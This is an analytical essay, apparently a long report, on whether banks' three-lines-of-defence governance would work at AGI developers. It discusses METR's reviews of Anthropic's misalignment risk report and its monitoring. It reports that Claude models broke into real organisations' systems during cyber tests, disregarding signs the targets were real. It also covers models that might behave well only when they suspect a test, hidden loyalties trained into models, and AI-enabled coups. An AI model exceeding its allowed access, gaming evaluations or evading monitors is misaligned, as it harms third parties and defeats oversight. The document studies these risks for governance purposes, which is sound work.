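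California law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. A developer has to honour a board veto if it promises one, but it doesn't have to promise one, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise less. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that one of these, the "frontier compliance framework", is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, California probably can't enforce the role of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the briefings to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

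SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger. Large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. Moore's account of what happened at HBOS illustrates why these protections matter. However, an employee who loses their job can sue only afterwards, whereas under the banking rules a chief executive must persuade the board before removing the CRO.

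New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, requires similar frameworks and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the leading ones. The office that oversees the act is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The department has long experience of examining risk functions, but under the act it will mostly review documents.

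Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits will be closer to a bank's external audit than to its third line. Their usefulness will depend largely on what the auditors examine, since an audit that only compared positions with limits would have missed what went wrong at UBS.

### METR's review of Anthropic's report

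METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, already provides some outside assurance and has examined developers' safety claims repeatedly this year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research.

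In October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. METR's best guess was that the rating was correct (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

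Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked a strong ability to do serious damage unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if a model did misbehave. METR found the first argument much more convincing than the others, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

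The source of the reassurance matters because a model's abilities are the part most certain to change. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, a 1% chance that it could act on them effectively, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. If the three are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to act, the chance of disaster rises to 5%, even though alignment and monitoring are no worse. These numbers are invented, and METR published nothing so precise. A bank would be in the same position if its losses were small because its trading desk was small, and nobody knew whether its risk limits worked.

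Anthropic's own policy says that an early case for safety may rely heavily on what models can't do, and that later cases will need evidence about the models' behaviour and the controls around them. METR's review suggests that Anthropic had not yet assembled that evidence in August.

METR based the October review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own work "relatively lightweight", so it judged the company's argument without testing the controls itself. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Still, the veto right makes METR's independence harder to demonstrate, as it would for a bank examiner who needed the bank's permission to publish.

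METR had much better access for two reports in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This time METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers of that assessment therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

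Anthropic currently decides whether a model is dangerous enough to require an outside review. Its policy requires one only if the company concludes that a model has crossed its main threshold for automating AI research and if the public report omits important information. The Trust can ask for a review at other times and must approve the choice of reviewer.

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR has about 35 employees, some with close social ties to people at AI companies, and it accepts free use of the companies' models, though not their money. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

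METR criticised Anthropic in May and October, which is evidence against the suspicion that its verdicts depend on friendship. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. The OCC could order Citibank to fix its risk management, but if METR finds that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't work, it can only tell the company and, within the limits of their agreement, the public.

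## What would three lines secure at an AGI developer?

Three working lines would probably help an AGI developer in four ways. Staff would make fewer careless errors, and executives would find it harder to move a safety threshold when a launch was close. Overruled objections would leave a written record, and directors would hear bad news sooner. The evidence from banks is fairly good for the reduction in careless errors and weaker for the other three benefits.

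### Why the bank model might transfer

A research team that has spent months on a model wants to release it, and the team's shares gain value if the model sells. If criminals then use it to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the release. Banks deal with this kind of conflict by giving control to staff who don't share in the gains, and that approach applies just as well when the possible loss isn't money.

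Like VaR, the result of a safety test depends on choices made by the people who run it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each of 50 hacking tasks every time it tries. With one attempt per task, it will complete about 5. With ten independent attempts per task, its chance of completing each one rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so it will complete about 33. Both results are accurate, but a team in a hurry will prefer to report the 5. SVB's managers faced a similar choice when they decided how long to assume depositors would stay.

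An AI developer's second line has an easier job than a bank's in one way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A safety function could spend weeks on each release, while a market risk manager may have an hour for a trade.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would fill each line at an AI company.

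| Line | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, under an executive such as the chief scientist | Find and reduce the risks of the models they build |
| Second | A risk team under a CRO, with legal and compliance staff | Give the first line expert help, monitor it and challenge it |
| Third | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive | Test the work of the first two lines and report to the board |

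Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to existing technical safety teams, because their members rarely think of risk management as their job. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adopts his three lines but allows safety teams in the second. The profile's version seems more practical, because a CRO whose staff couldn't run a capability test would depend on the research team's figures, much as UBS's risk staff depended on credit ratings.

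The term "safety team" covers two jobs. Researchers who train a model to behave well are helping to build it, so they belong in the first line, while those who test the finished model could work for the CRO. Developers haven't always made this distinction clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies, found it unclear whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was in the first line or the second.

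Schuett expects the model to expose risks that nobody is managing, find precautions that work only on paper, and give directors information that hasn't come through the executives. He says he found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk in any industry. Some research covers internal audit alone, but much of it measures opinions. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did.

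### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes a fuller argument for the third line. The CRO reports to the board on how much risk the company is taking, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report.

Safety test results can mislead the board in several ways. The developer may never have tested for the ability that matters, or the people who built the model may have explained away a worrying result. Auditors can look for both problems with ordinary methods, such as comparing the company's list of tests with its competitors' lists and sitting in on meetings about the results. But they would need research skills to tell whether a model will behave the same way outside the laboratory, or whether it behaved well only because it recognised the test.

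Auditors could also check whether the company keeps its promises. A developer that has promised to pause if its safeguards are inadequate has a strong financial reason to judge them adequate. An engineer who thinks a research lead is hiding a result could go to the auditors, who don't work for the lead and can see confidential material without leaking it.

Schuett acknowledges three limits. First, audits can slow releases. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Second, senior managers can capture the auditors through informal pressure, even when the auditors report to the board. Third, the benefits depend on the people in the roles, and few candidates know both auditing and AI.

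To get around the shortage, Gomez and colleagues suggest that the company employ its own chief audit executive, who would bring in outside specialists for the most technical work. The company's own auditors could handle the most sensitive material, such as the files that make up an unreleased model.

They also warn against auditing only committees and procedures, which is the cheapest kind of audit. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and its incident response plans, but the attackers got in through a known flaw that nobody had patched. Auditors who can't interview staff or see incident records and system logs can confirm that a rule exists, but not that staff follow it.

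Banks typically audit high-risk areas once a year. At one release every 110 days, a yearly audit would cover fewer than one release in three. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest adding six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens, and continuous automated checks.

### One release, from threshold to audit

Suppose a developer's board approves a rule in January, before training begins. Under this rule, if the new model can complete 20 of 50 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, the company may not release it to the public until its safeguards block 99% of harmful requests in a test. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of commitment to a medical trial, where researchers write down in advance what will count as success. Otherwise, people tend to change the pass mark to fit the result.

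The research team finishes the model in June and plans to launch it two weeks later. The team owns the risk, so it runs its own tests and fixes the problems it finds. It reports that the model completed 5 of the 50 tasks, with one attempt at each.

The safety function, whose head reports to both the chief executive and the board, runs the test as the rule describes and gets 33. It then sends the model 1,000 harmful requests, and the safeguards block 960, so the launch can't go ahead.

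The head of product objects that ten of the tasks resemble published exercises, so the model may have memorised the answers. This is a fair point, but excluding those ten tasks would still leave at least 23 successes, which is above the mark. The head of product also says that a competitor will launch first. That might persuade the board to change the rule for future models, but it doesn't affect what this model can do.

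They settle on a smaller release, as the trading desk did when it made half its trade. Fifty vetted customers get the model under close monitoring while engineers improve the safeguards. Three weeks later the safety function tests the safeguards again, with 1,000 new requests because the engineers have seen the old ones. The safeguards block 992, and the public launch goes ahead. If the chief executive had wanted to launch in June anyway, the decision would have gone to the board's risk committee, with the safety function's written objection attached.

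In the autumn, internal audit picks this release for review. Gomez and colleagues list tests that auditors could use. The auditors could compare the decision with the stated threshold, look for releases that went ahead despite a recorded objection, and judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. They could also compare digital fingerprints, short codes that change if a model's files change, to confirm that customers are using the model that the safety function tested.

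Suppose the fingerprints differ because the research team trained the model for another ten days after the final test to improve its coding, and nobody tested it again. No one lied, but the board approved the launch based on results from a different model. The auditors have the safety function repeat the tests and report the lapse to the audit committee. They also compare the board's papers with the raw results. If the directors never saw both the 5 and the 33, they don't know how much the research team's own figures can understate a danger.

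The audit comes months after the launch, so it mostly protects later releases. It may also make the research team more careful in June, if they expect an audit in the autumn.

### Which line should have caught the 2026 test failures?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in each test a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments.

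Neither company knew this until late July, when Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a breakout by its own models. Anthropic found three incidents. It could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. It also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Three lines of defence could have closed the connection, although they can't make a model behave well.

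The people running the tests were responsible for the easiest check. Before the first run, one of them could have tried to load a web page from inside the environment. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

The bank model is slightly awkward at an AGI developer, because testing for dangerous abilities is the second line's main job. A risk manager can't lose the bank's money by calculating a desk's value at risk, but a safety team that tells a model to attack a computer network can cause real damage. For that test, the safety team is taking the risk and should count as the first line, so someone else needs to check its precautions.

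A second line that covered the whole company would have required proof that every such test was sealed off, whoever ran it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company began strengthening its defences in April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But that work missed safety tests, "and third-party evaluations above all", where the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Schuett expects three lines to expose this kind of gap, in which two groups can each assume that the other has checked. Credit Suisse left a similar gap after the Malachite default, when it looked for clients like Malachite in only one part of the bank.

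Internal auditors begin by listing every activity that might need an audit. If the list had included tests run in partners' environments, an auditor might have examined one. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so an auditor who read a random 1% of them would have had about a 6% chance of seeing one. An auditor who tried the internet connection in a few of Irregular's environments would have been much more likely to find the problem, if the fault was common.

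An annual audit might still have been too slow. If a fault appears on a random day, a yearly check finds it after six months on average, about as long as this problem went undiscovered after the first known break-in. A quarterly check would find it after about six weeks. The right check is also easy to name in hindsight, and an auditor planning the year's work in January would have had many other things to worry about.

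The first line therefore had the best chance of preventing the break-ins. Anthropic now asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the runs as they happen. An audit function could check whether the partners take both steps.

Anthropic found the evidence that led it to the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. Its own search had missed that evidence. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that people find more of their own mistakes when they have to show their work to someone else.

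### How far the bank evidence goes

The best evidence that a second line reduces careless errors is Berg's mortgage study, where the risk managers could refuse loans and earned nothing from approving them. A safety function that can delay a release, and whose staff don't gain from the launch, would have the same two advantages. It might have less effect than the risk managers did, because it would be judging a new technology, while the bank already knew what a bad loan looked like.

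Anthropic's recent experience also suggests that stopping work until someone has checked it can uncover many errors. In April 2026 it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the tasks on which it trains models by rewarding success. New environments had been arriving faster than staff could vet them. Anthropic says it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, as JPMorgan's risk staff did when a model predicted a $6.3 billion loss.

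Testing the controls themselves can also reveal flaws quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An internal auditor with the same skills could run such tests all year.

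The evidence on thresholds comes mostly from banks that moved them. Lehman and Credit Suisse raised limits they had already broken, while JPMorgan and SVB changed how they measured the risk. A developer would therefore need to protect the method as well as the number, because a threshold of 20 tasks means little if the research team can choose how many attempts to count. Tests go out of date, so the board needs a way to change them. It could allow changes for the next model but not for one the company has already started testing. None of the bank studies covered earlier measured whether this kind of rule works. Ellul and Yerramilli's index, for example, doesn't record who can change a limit.

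A written record of objections would probably be better at showing who made a bad decision than at stopping it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record, before each major decision, what the evidence was, who challenged it and who decided. Lehman's emails preserved Antoncic's objection, while at HBOS people were still disputing years later what had happened. But the emails didn't stop Lehman's executives from overruling her. An executive who has to sign a reply to the objection might think harder, because an investigator could later read it.

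Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a later review should judge the decision on what people knew at the time. They also suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which would be more informative for directors than counting vetoes.

Boards sometimes learn of problems far too late, as Lehman's did. The evidence that a better-informed board reduces risk is weaker. Ellul and Yerramilli's results on risk committees may not be causal, and Aebi and colleagues' finding on reporting lines depends on too few banks.

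An engineer at an AI developer may see the first sign of trouble and not recognise it. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A duty to report any unexplained breach within a few days would have brought the traffic to the attention of people with time to investigate, though they might have misread it too.

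A board also needs a way to check bad news about the chief executive. The OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023 reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Altman soon returned, and some of those directors left the board. Internal auditors could have investigated the directors' suspicions before the board acted on them, though Schuett does not claim that this would have changed the outcome.

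## What would three lines fail to secure at an AGI developer?

Three lines of defence would not restrain a chief executive and a board who agreed to do something dangerous, because all three lines answer to them. The lines also can't provide a record of past AI catastrophes to measure risk against, create an outside authority with the power to close the company, or control competitors. Stronger protections for the people in the lines would help restrain the chief executive and board, but would do little about competitors.

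### When the leaders are the danger

At a well-run developer, the head of the safety function could take a dispute to the chief executive and then to the board, and the auditors could go straight to the audit committee. These routes work when someone lower in the company is hiding a risk. They don't help if the chief executive and the directors all want to take the risk, as at Lehman, because the dispute only reaches people who have already decided to take it.

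The leaders of an AGI developer might be able to do much more harm than the leaders of a bank, who can lose a great deal of money by agreeing on a bad strategy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects would be best placed to try.

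The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies and workers have to keep the economy running, so a ruler fails if enough of them refuse. AI that outperformed the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design could weaken this restraint in three ways:

- Leaders could replace people who might refuse with AI systems that obey only them.
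- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then serve that person while appearing to serve its users.
- A few executives could keep the strongest models for themselves, and so have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody else could match.

Suppose a chief executive restricts the newest model to five people, citing the risk of theft. The safety function would probably approve, since tight access is good security. The five then use the model to build a successor that is secretly loyal to the chief executive, and the army buys the successor to run its drones. The chief executive could then use the drones to stage a coup, though each earlier step could have looked like ordinary business.

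This is a forecast about AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and an army would presumably test any AI it bought. Internal checks could also make a plot harder. The second line could keep records of who uses the strongest models and for what, and auditors could test models for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend such measures, along with giving several independent groups access to the most powerful models.

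The three lines would help partly by adding people who might expose a plot. If a plot needs three people to keep quiet, and each has an independent 20% chance of exposing it, it stays secret about half the time (0.8³). If it needs ten, it stays secret about 11% of the time. But a leader can choose people for their loyalty, and if AI systems did the work of the three lines, fewer people would have to keep quiet.

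A failed plot could be dangerous too. One participant in the paper's online discussion pointed out that a leader attempting a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it. An AI with goals of its own could then take power for itself.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

In 2023 OpenAI's board looked well placed to restrain a chief executive. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Most of the directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity (OpenAI, 2023). On 17 November the board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman, after four of its six directors decided that he "was not consistently candid" with the board.

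More of their reasons came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the four, described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another of the four, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tasha McCauley, a third, testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra.

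The testimony most relevant to the second line came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. If she is right, OpenAI's chief executive tried to avoid a safety review by telling a colleague that it wasn't needed.

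The staff forced the board to back down. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he was back in his job after five days. Murati, the board's interim chief executive, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Sutskever signed the staff letter and testified that he did so to save the company. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, noted in a letter to Altman that three of the four directors who had voted against him were replaced. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the new board.

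OpenAI's account is less alarming. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI strengthened its policy on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

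Toner and McCauley answered that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024). Altman denied in court that he was dishonest.

Both accounts come from people with something at stake. The committee that commissioned the review belonged to a board that owed its existence to Altman's return. The later testimony came in a lawsuit by Musk, who runs a competing AI company. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors. The accounts are also partly compatible, because directors who had no dispute with their chief executive about safety might still want a chief executive they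 could believe when a dispute arose.

Whoever was right, the board had the legal power to fire the chief executive but couldn't enforce the decision. A bank's board could face the same problem if its most valuable staff threatened to leave together. The problem is worse at an AI developer, because a few hundred researchers account for most of the company's value, and a rival with enough chips can hire them within days.

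The staff's power to leave protected Altman in 2023, but it could also restrain a chief executive whose plans they found monstrous. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of restraint. If AI systems could do the researchers' jobs, a chief executive wouldn't need 700 people to stay.

### A disaster with no record and no recovery

A bank estimates its losses from long records of defaults and prices, then holds capital, which is shareholders' money, to absorb losses larger than expected. An AI developer has no record of catastrophes from which to make such an estimate.

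A clean record is weak evidence that a very rare disaster won't happen. Suppose a developer has released 30 models without a catastrophe, and every release carried the same risk. If that risk were 9.5%, the developer would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through all 30 safely (0.905³⁰). So the record can rule out risks above 9.5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 safe releases, or about 900 years at one every 110 days. Even that would be too optimistic, because new models can do things the old ones couldn't.

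Capital is no easier to transfer. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Suppose a company worth that much can release a model with a 99% chance of earning it $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Its shareholders can lose only what they own, so on average they gain 0.99 × $20 billion − 0.01 × $852 billion, or about $11 billion. Counting all the harm, the release loses about $80 billion on average.

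This is the same temptation as the bank's coin flip. Regulators reduce it at banks by requiring more capital, so that shareholders bear more of any loss. To cover $10 trillion, the AI developer would need capital worth almost 12 times the whole company. Even that much capital would help only if money could repair the harm. Money could not compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe that killed most people, and nobody would be able to demand compensation if the catastrophe put someone permanently in power.

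The best reply is that banks' records are less useful than they look. UBS had years of prices for AAA securities, but they were almost no help in judging the risk of super-senior CDOs. Engineers in other industries also have to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. For a nuclear plant, they estimate how often each pump, valve and alarm fails, then work out how often enough of them would fail together to cause an accident. Three lines could help an AI developer collect similar data. The six break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, for example, are evidence about how often a model ignores signs that its target is real.

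Near misses are worth recording, and many of the harms an AI model could do are recoverable. But unlike a pump, a model with hidden goals might try to defeat its safeguards. It might behave well whenever it suspected a test and then get past several safeguards at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates could greatly understate the danger. A board can set a limit on how many hacking tasks a model completes, but nobody yet knows how to turn that number into a reliable probability of catastrophe.

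### No supervisor behind the risk officer

When a bank's CRO refuses a request, the chief executive has to consider what the supervisor would think, because the supervisor can restrict the bank or help to close it. By contrast, most American state laws on AI only require disclosure. The European Commission can fine a developer under the AI Act and ask it to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

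Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could earn an extra $2 billion by launching before its safeguards were ready. The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, so the developer would gain $500 million by launching early even if the fine were certain. If the authorities could close the company, and it was worth $852 billion, a 1% chance of closure would cost it $8.5 billion on average. A safety officer who could point to that risk would find it much easier to delay the launch.

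Bank supervisors sometimes fail to use their powers in time, as happened at SVB and JPMorgan. A new AI authority would have less experience and would struggle to hire people who understood the models.

Regulators closed SVB and protected its depositors. Closing an AI developer after a disaster would achieve much less, because it wouldn't recover model files that thieves had copied or copies the model had made of itself on other computers. An AI authority would need to act before the harm, on weaker evidence than bank supervisors usually have. The need to act early makes a slow supervisor more dangerous in AI than in banking, but it is also a reason not to leave the early decisions entirely to the company.

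### Competitors and the price of delay

Suppose a model earns $100 million a day while it is the best on the market, and a competitor will overtake it on a fixed date. A three-week delay to fix the safeguards would cost the developer $2.1 billion. If major releases come every 110 days, those three weeks are about a fifth of the model's time in the lead. With no competitor close behind, the developer would still earn most of that money, three weeks later. The evidence that the safeguards are weak is the same in both cases, but in a race the safety function has to persuade the chief executive to give up much more.

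If both developers delayed, neither would fall behind the other. But each would rather launch first, whatever the other does, and neither company's safety function can stop the other's launch.

Banks face this pressure too, as Lehman did when it dropped its limit on single deals. The firms that cut their subprime holdings early did better in the end. A cautious AI developer might likewise win customers after a competitor's disaster, but that would be no comfort if the disaster harmed everyone.

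The developers' leaders could also agree to slow down. In September 2026, Newsroom America relayed a report that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were advocating a slowdown in AI development. Internal auditors would be useful because each company would want evidence that the other was keeping to the agreement. But they would work for the company they were checking, so a competitor would have good reason to want its own inspectors or a public authority's.

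#### The computing power OpenAI promised

Competition affects how a developer uses its computing power as well as when it launches products, since a chip used for safety research isn't training or running a product. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by Sutskever and fellow researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

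By May 2024, both had announced they were leaving. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

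Five of the six sources said access got worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023, although one said it had been a problem from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources said he was the only person on the team with enough political influence to win arguments over chips. A safety team can easily lose its budget if that budget depends on one person's standing, especially when that person has just tried to fire the chief executive.

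Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured close testing of current models over theoretical work on future ones. In a letter published by Schatz (2024), senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, and the company said it would. Altman then described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

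The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent AI, which is much narrower than safety in general. Lawfare published the harsher view that the team's end was best explained by OpenAI no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence doesn't establish that, since a company could take the risk seriously and prefer a different kind of research, or simply want the chips for products.

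The pledge was also too vague for anyone to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023. The team might then have expected 20,000 chips throughout, 5,000 throughout, or 1,000 for three years and most of the rest at the end. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date". If the company tripled its chips every year, it would have 2.7 million after three years, and even the full 20,000 would be 0.7% of them.

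The Superalignment team researched how to build controllable AI, so it was mostly a first-line team. But a second-line team that tests models also needs chips, and would have to ask the same executives for them.

### Four ways to strengthen the lines

The table shows how far four remedies would go towards solving each problem.

| Remedy | Leaders acting together | No record, no recovery | No supervisor | Competitors' speed |
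|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider must approve the safety head's removal | Stops them firing an objector | No help | Little help | No help |
| Safety staff must report to a public authority | Makes secrecy harder | Builds a record of near misses | Gives an authority information, but no new powers | Helps only if it covers every developer |
| The safety function gets a fixed share of money and chips | Stops them starving it | Pays for more tests | No help | Makes tests faster |
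| Trustees without equity control the board | Removes the trustees' profit motive | No help | No help | Reduces the reward for being first |

#### Removal only with outside consent

EU banking rules require the board's approval to remove a chief risk officer, but this doesn't protect the officer if the board sides with the chief executive. To remove its head of safety, an AI developer could require the consent of someone outside the company, such as a public authority or a trust whose members the company's leaders don't choose. The chief executive and the board then couldn't, on their own, fire the head of safety for refusing a launch they both wanted.

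Requiring an outsider's consent to dismiss the safety head would protect someone who objects to a launch, but that protection would be worth less if the leaders could launch anyway. The rule therefore needs a veto or a duty to report alongside it. It could also keep an incompetent safety head in place, because an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the safety head's judgement is bad or the leaders just dislike it. Extending the rule to directors might have kept all four of Altman's opponents on OpenAI's board, but it wouldn't have stopped 700 employees from threatening to leave.

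#### A duty to report to a public authority

An AI developer's safety head could have a duty to tell a public authority, as well as the board, whenever leaders overruled an objection or released a model without the required review. The safety board in Murati's account would then have had to report any release that bypassed it, regardless of what Altman had told her about the lawyers.

A legal duty to raise concerns works better than permission to do so, because staff wouldn't have to decide whether to challenge the company and a contract couldn't override the duty. Kahn reports that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI with questions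 about its agreements with staff (Grassley, 2024). Current and former employees of AI companies had already asked, in an open letter reprinted in Senate testimony by Saunders (2024), for a safe way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

The authority would still need the power to act and people who understood the reports. Relying on one authority is also dangerous, because Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as company executives. If a president and a chief executive colluded, a report to an agency the president controlled would warn the wrong person. Sending the same report to a legislative committee would make such collusion harder.

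#### A guaranteed share of money and chips

Fixing the safety function's share of computing power would stop leaders from cutting it to punish an objection. The Superalignment pledge shows that the rule would have to set a percentage of the chips in use each month, define safety work, and name someone outside the product teams to decide how to use the share. Internal audit could check the company's usage records against the rule every quarter.

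More chips would also reduce the cost of delay a little. If a test takes three weeks and can run in parallel, twice as many chips might cut it to a week and a half, saving about $1 billion in the earlier example. But no percentage is right for every year, and a fixed one could leave chips idle while useful work waited elsewhere. Leaders could also relabel ordinary product testing as safety work, so people would probably argue more about what counts as safety work than about the percentage. And leaders could still overrule a well-resourced safety function on every launch.

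#### Trustees without equity

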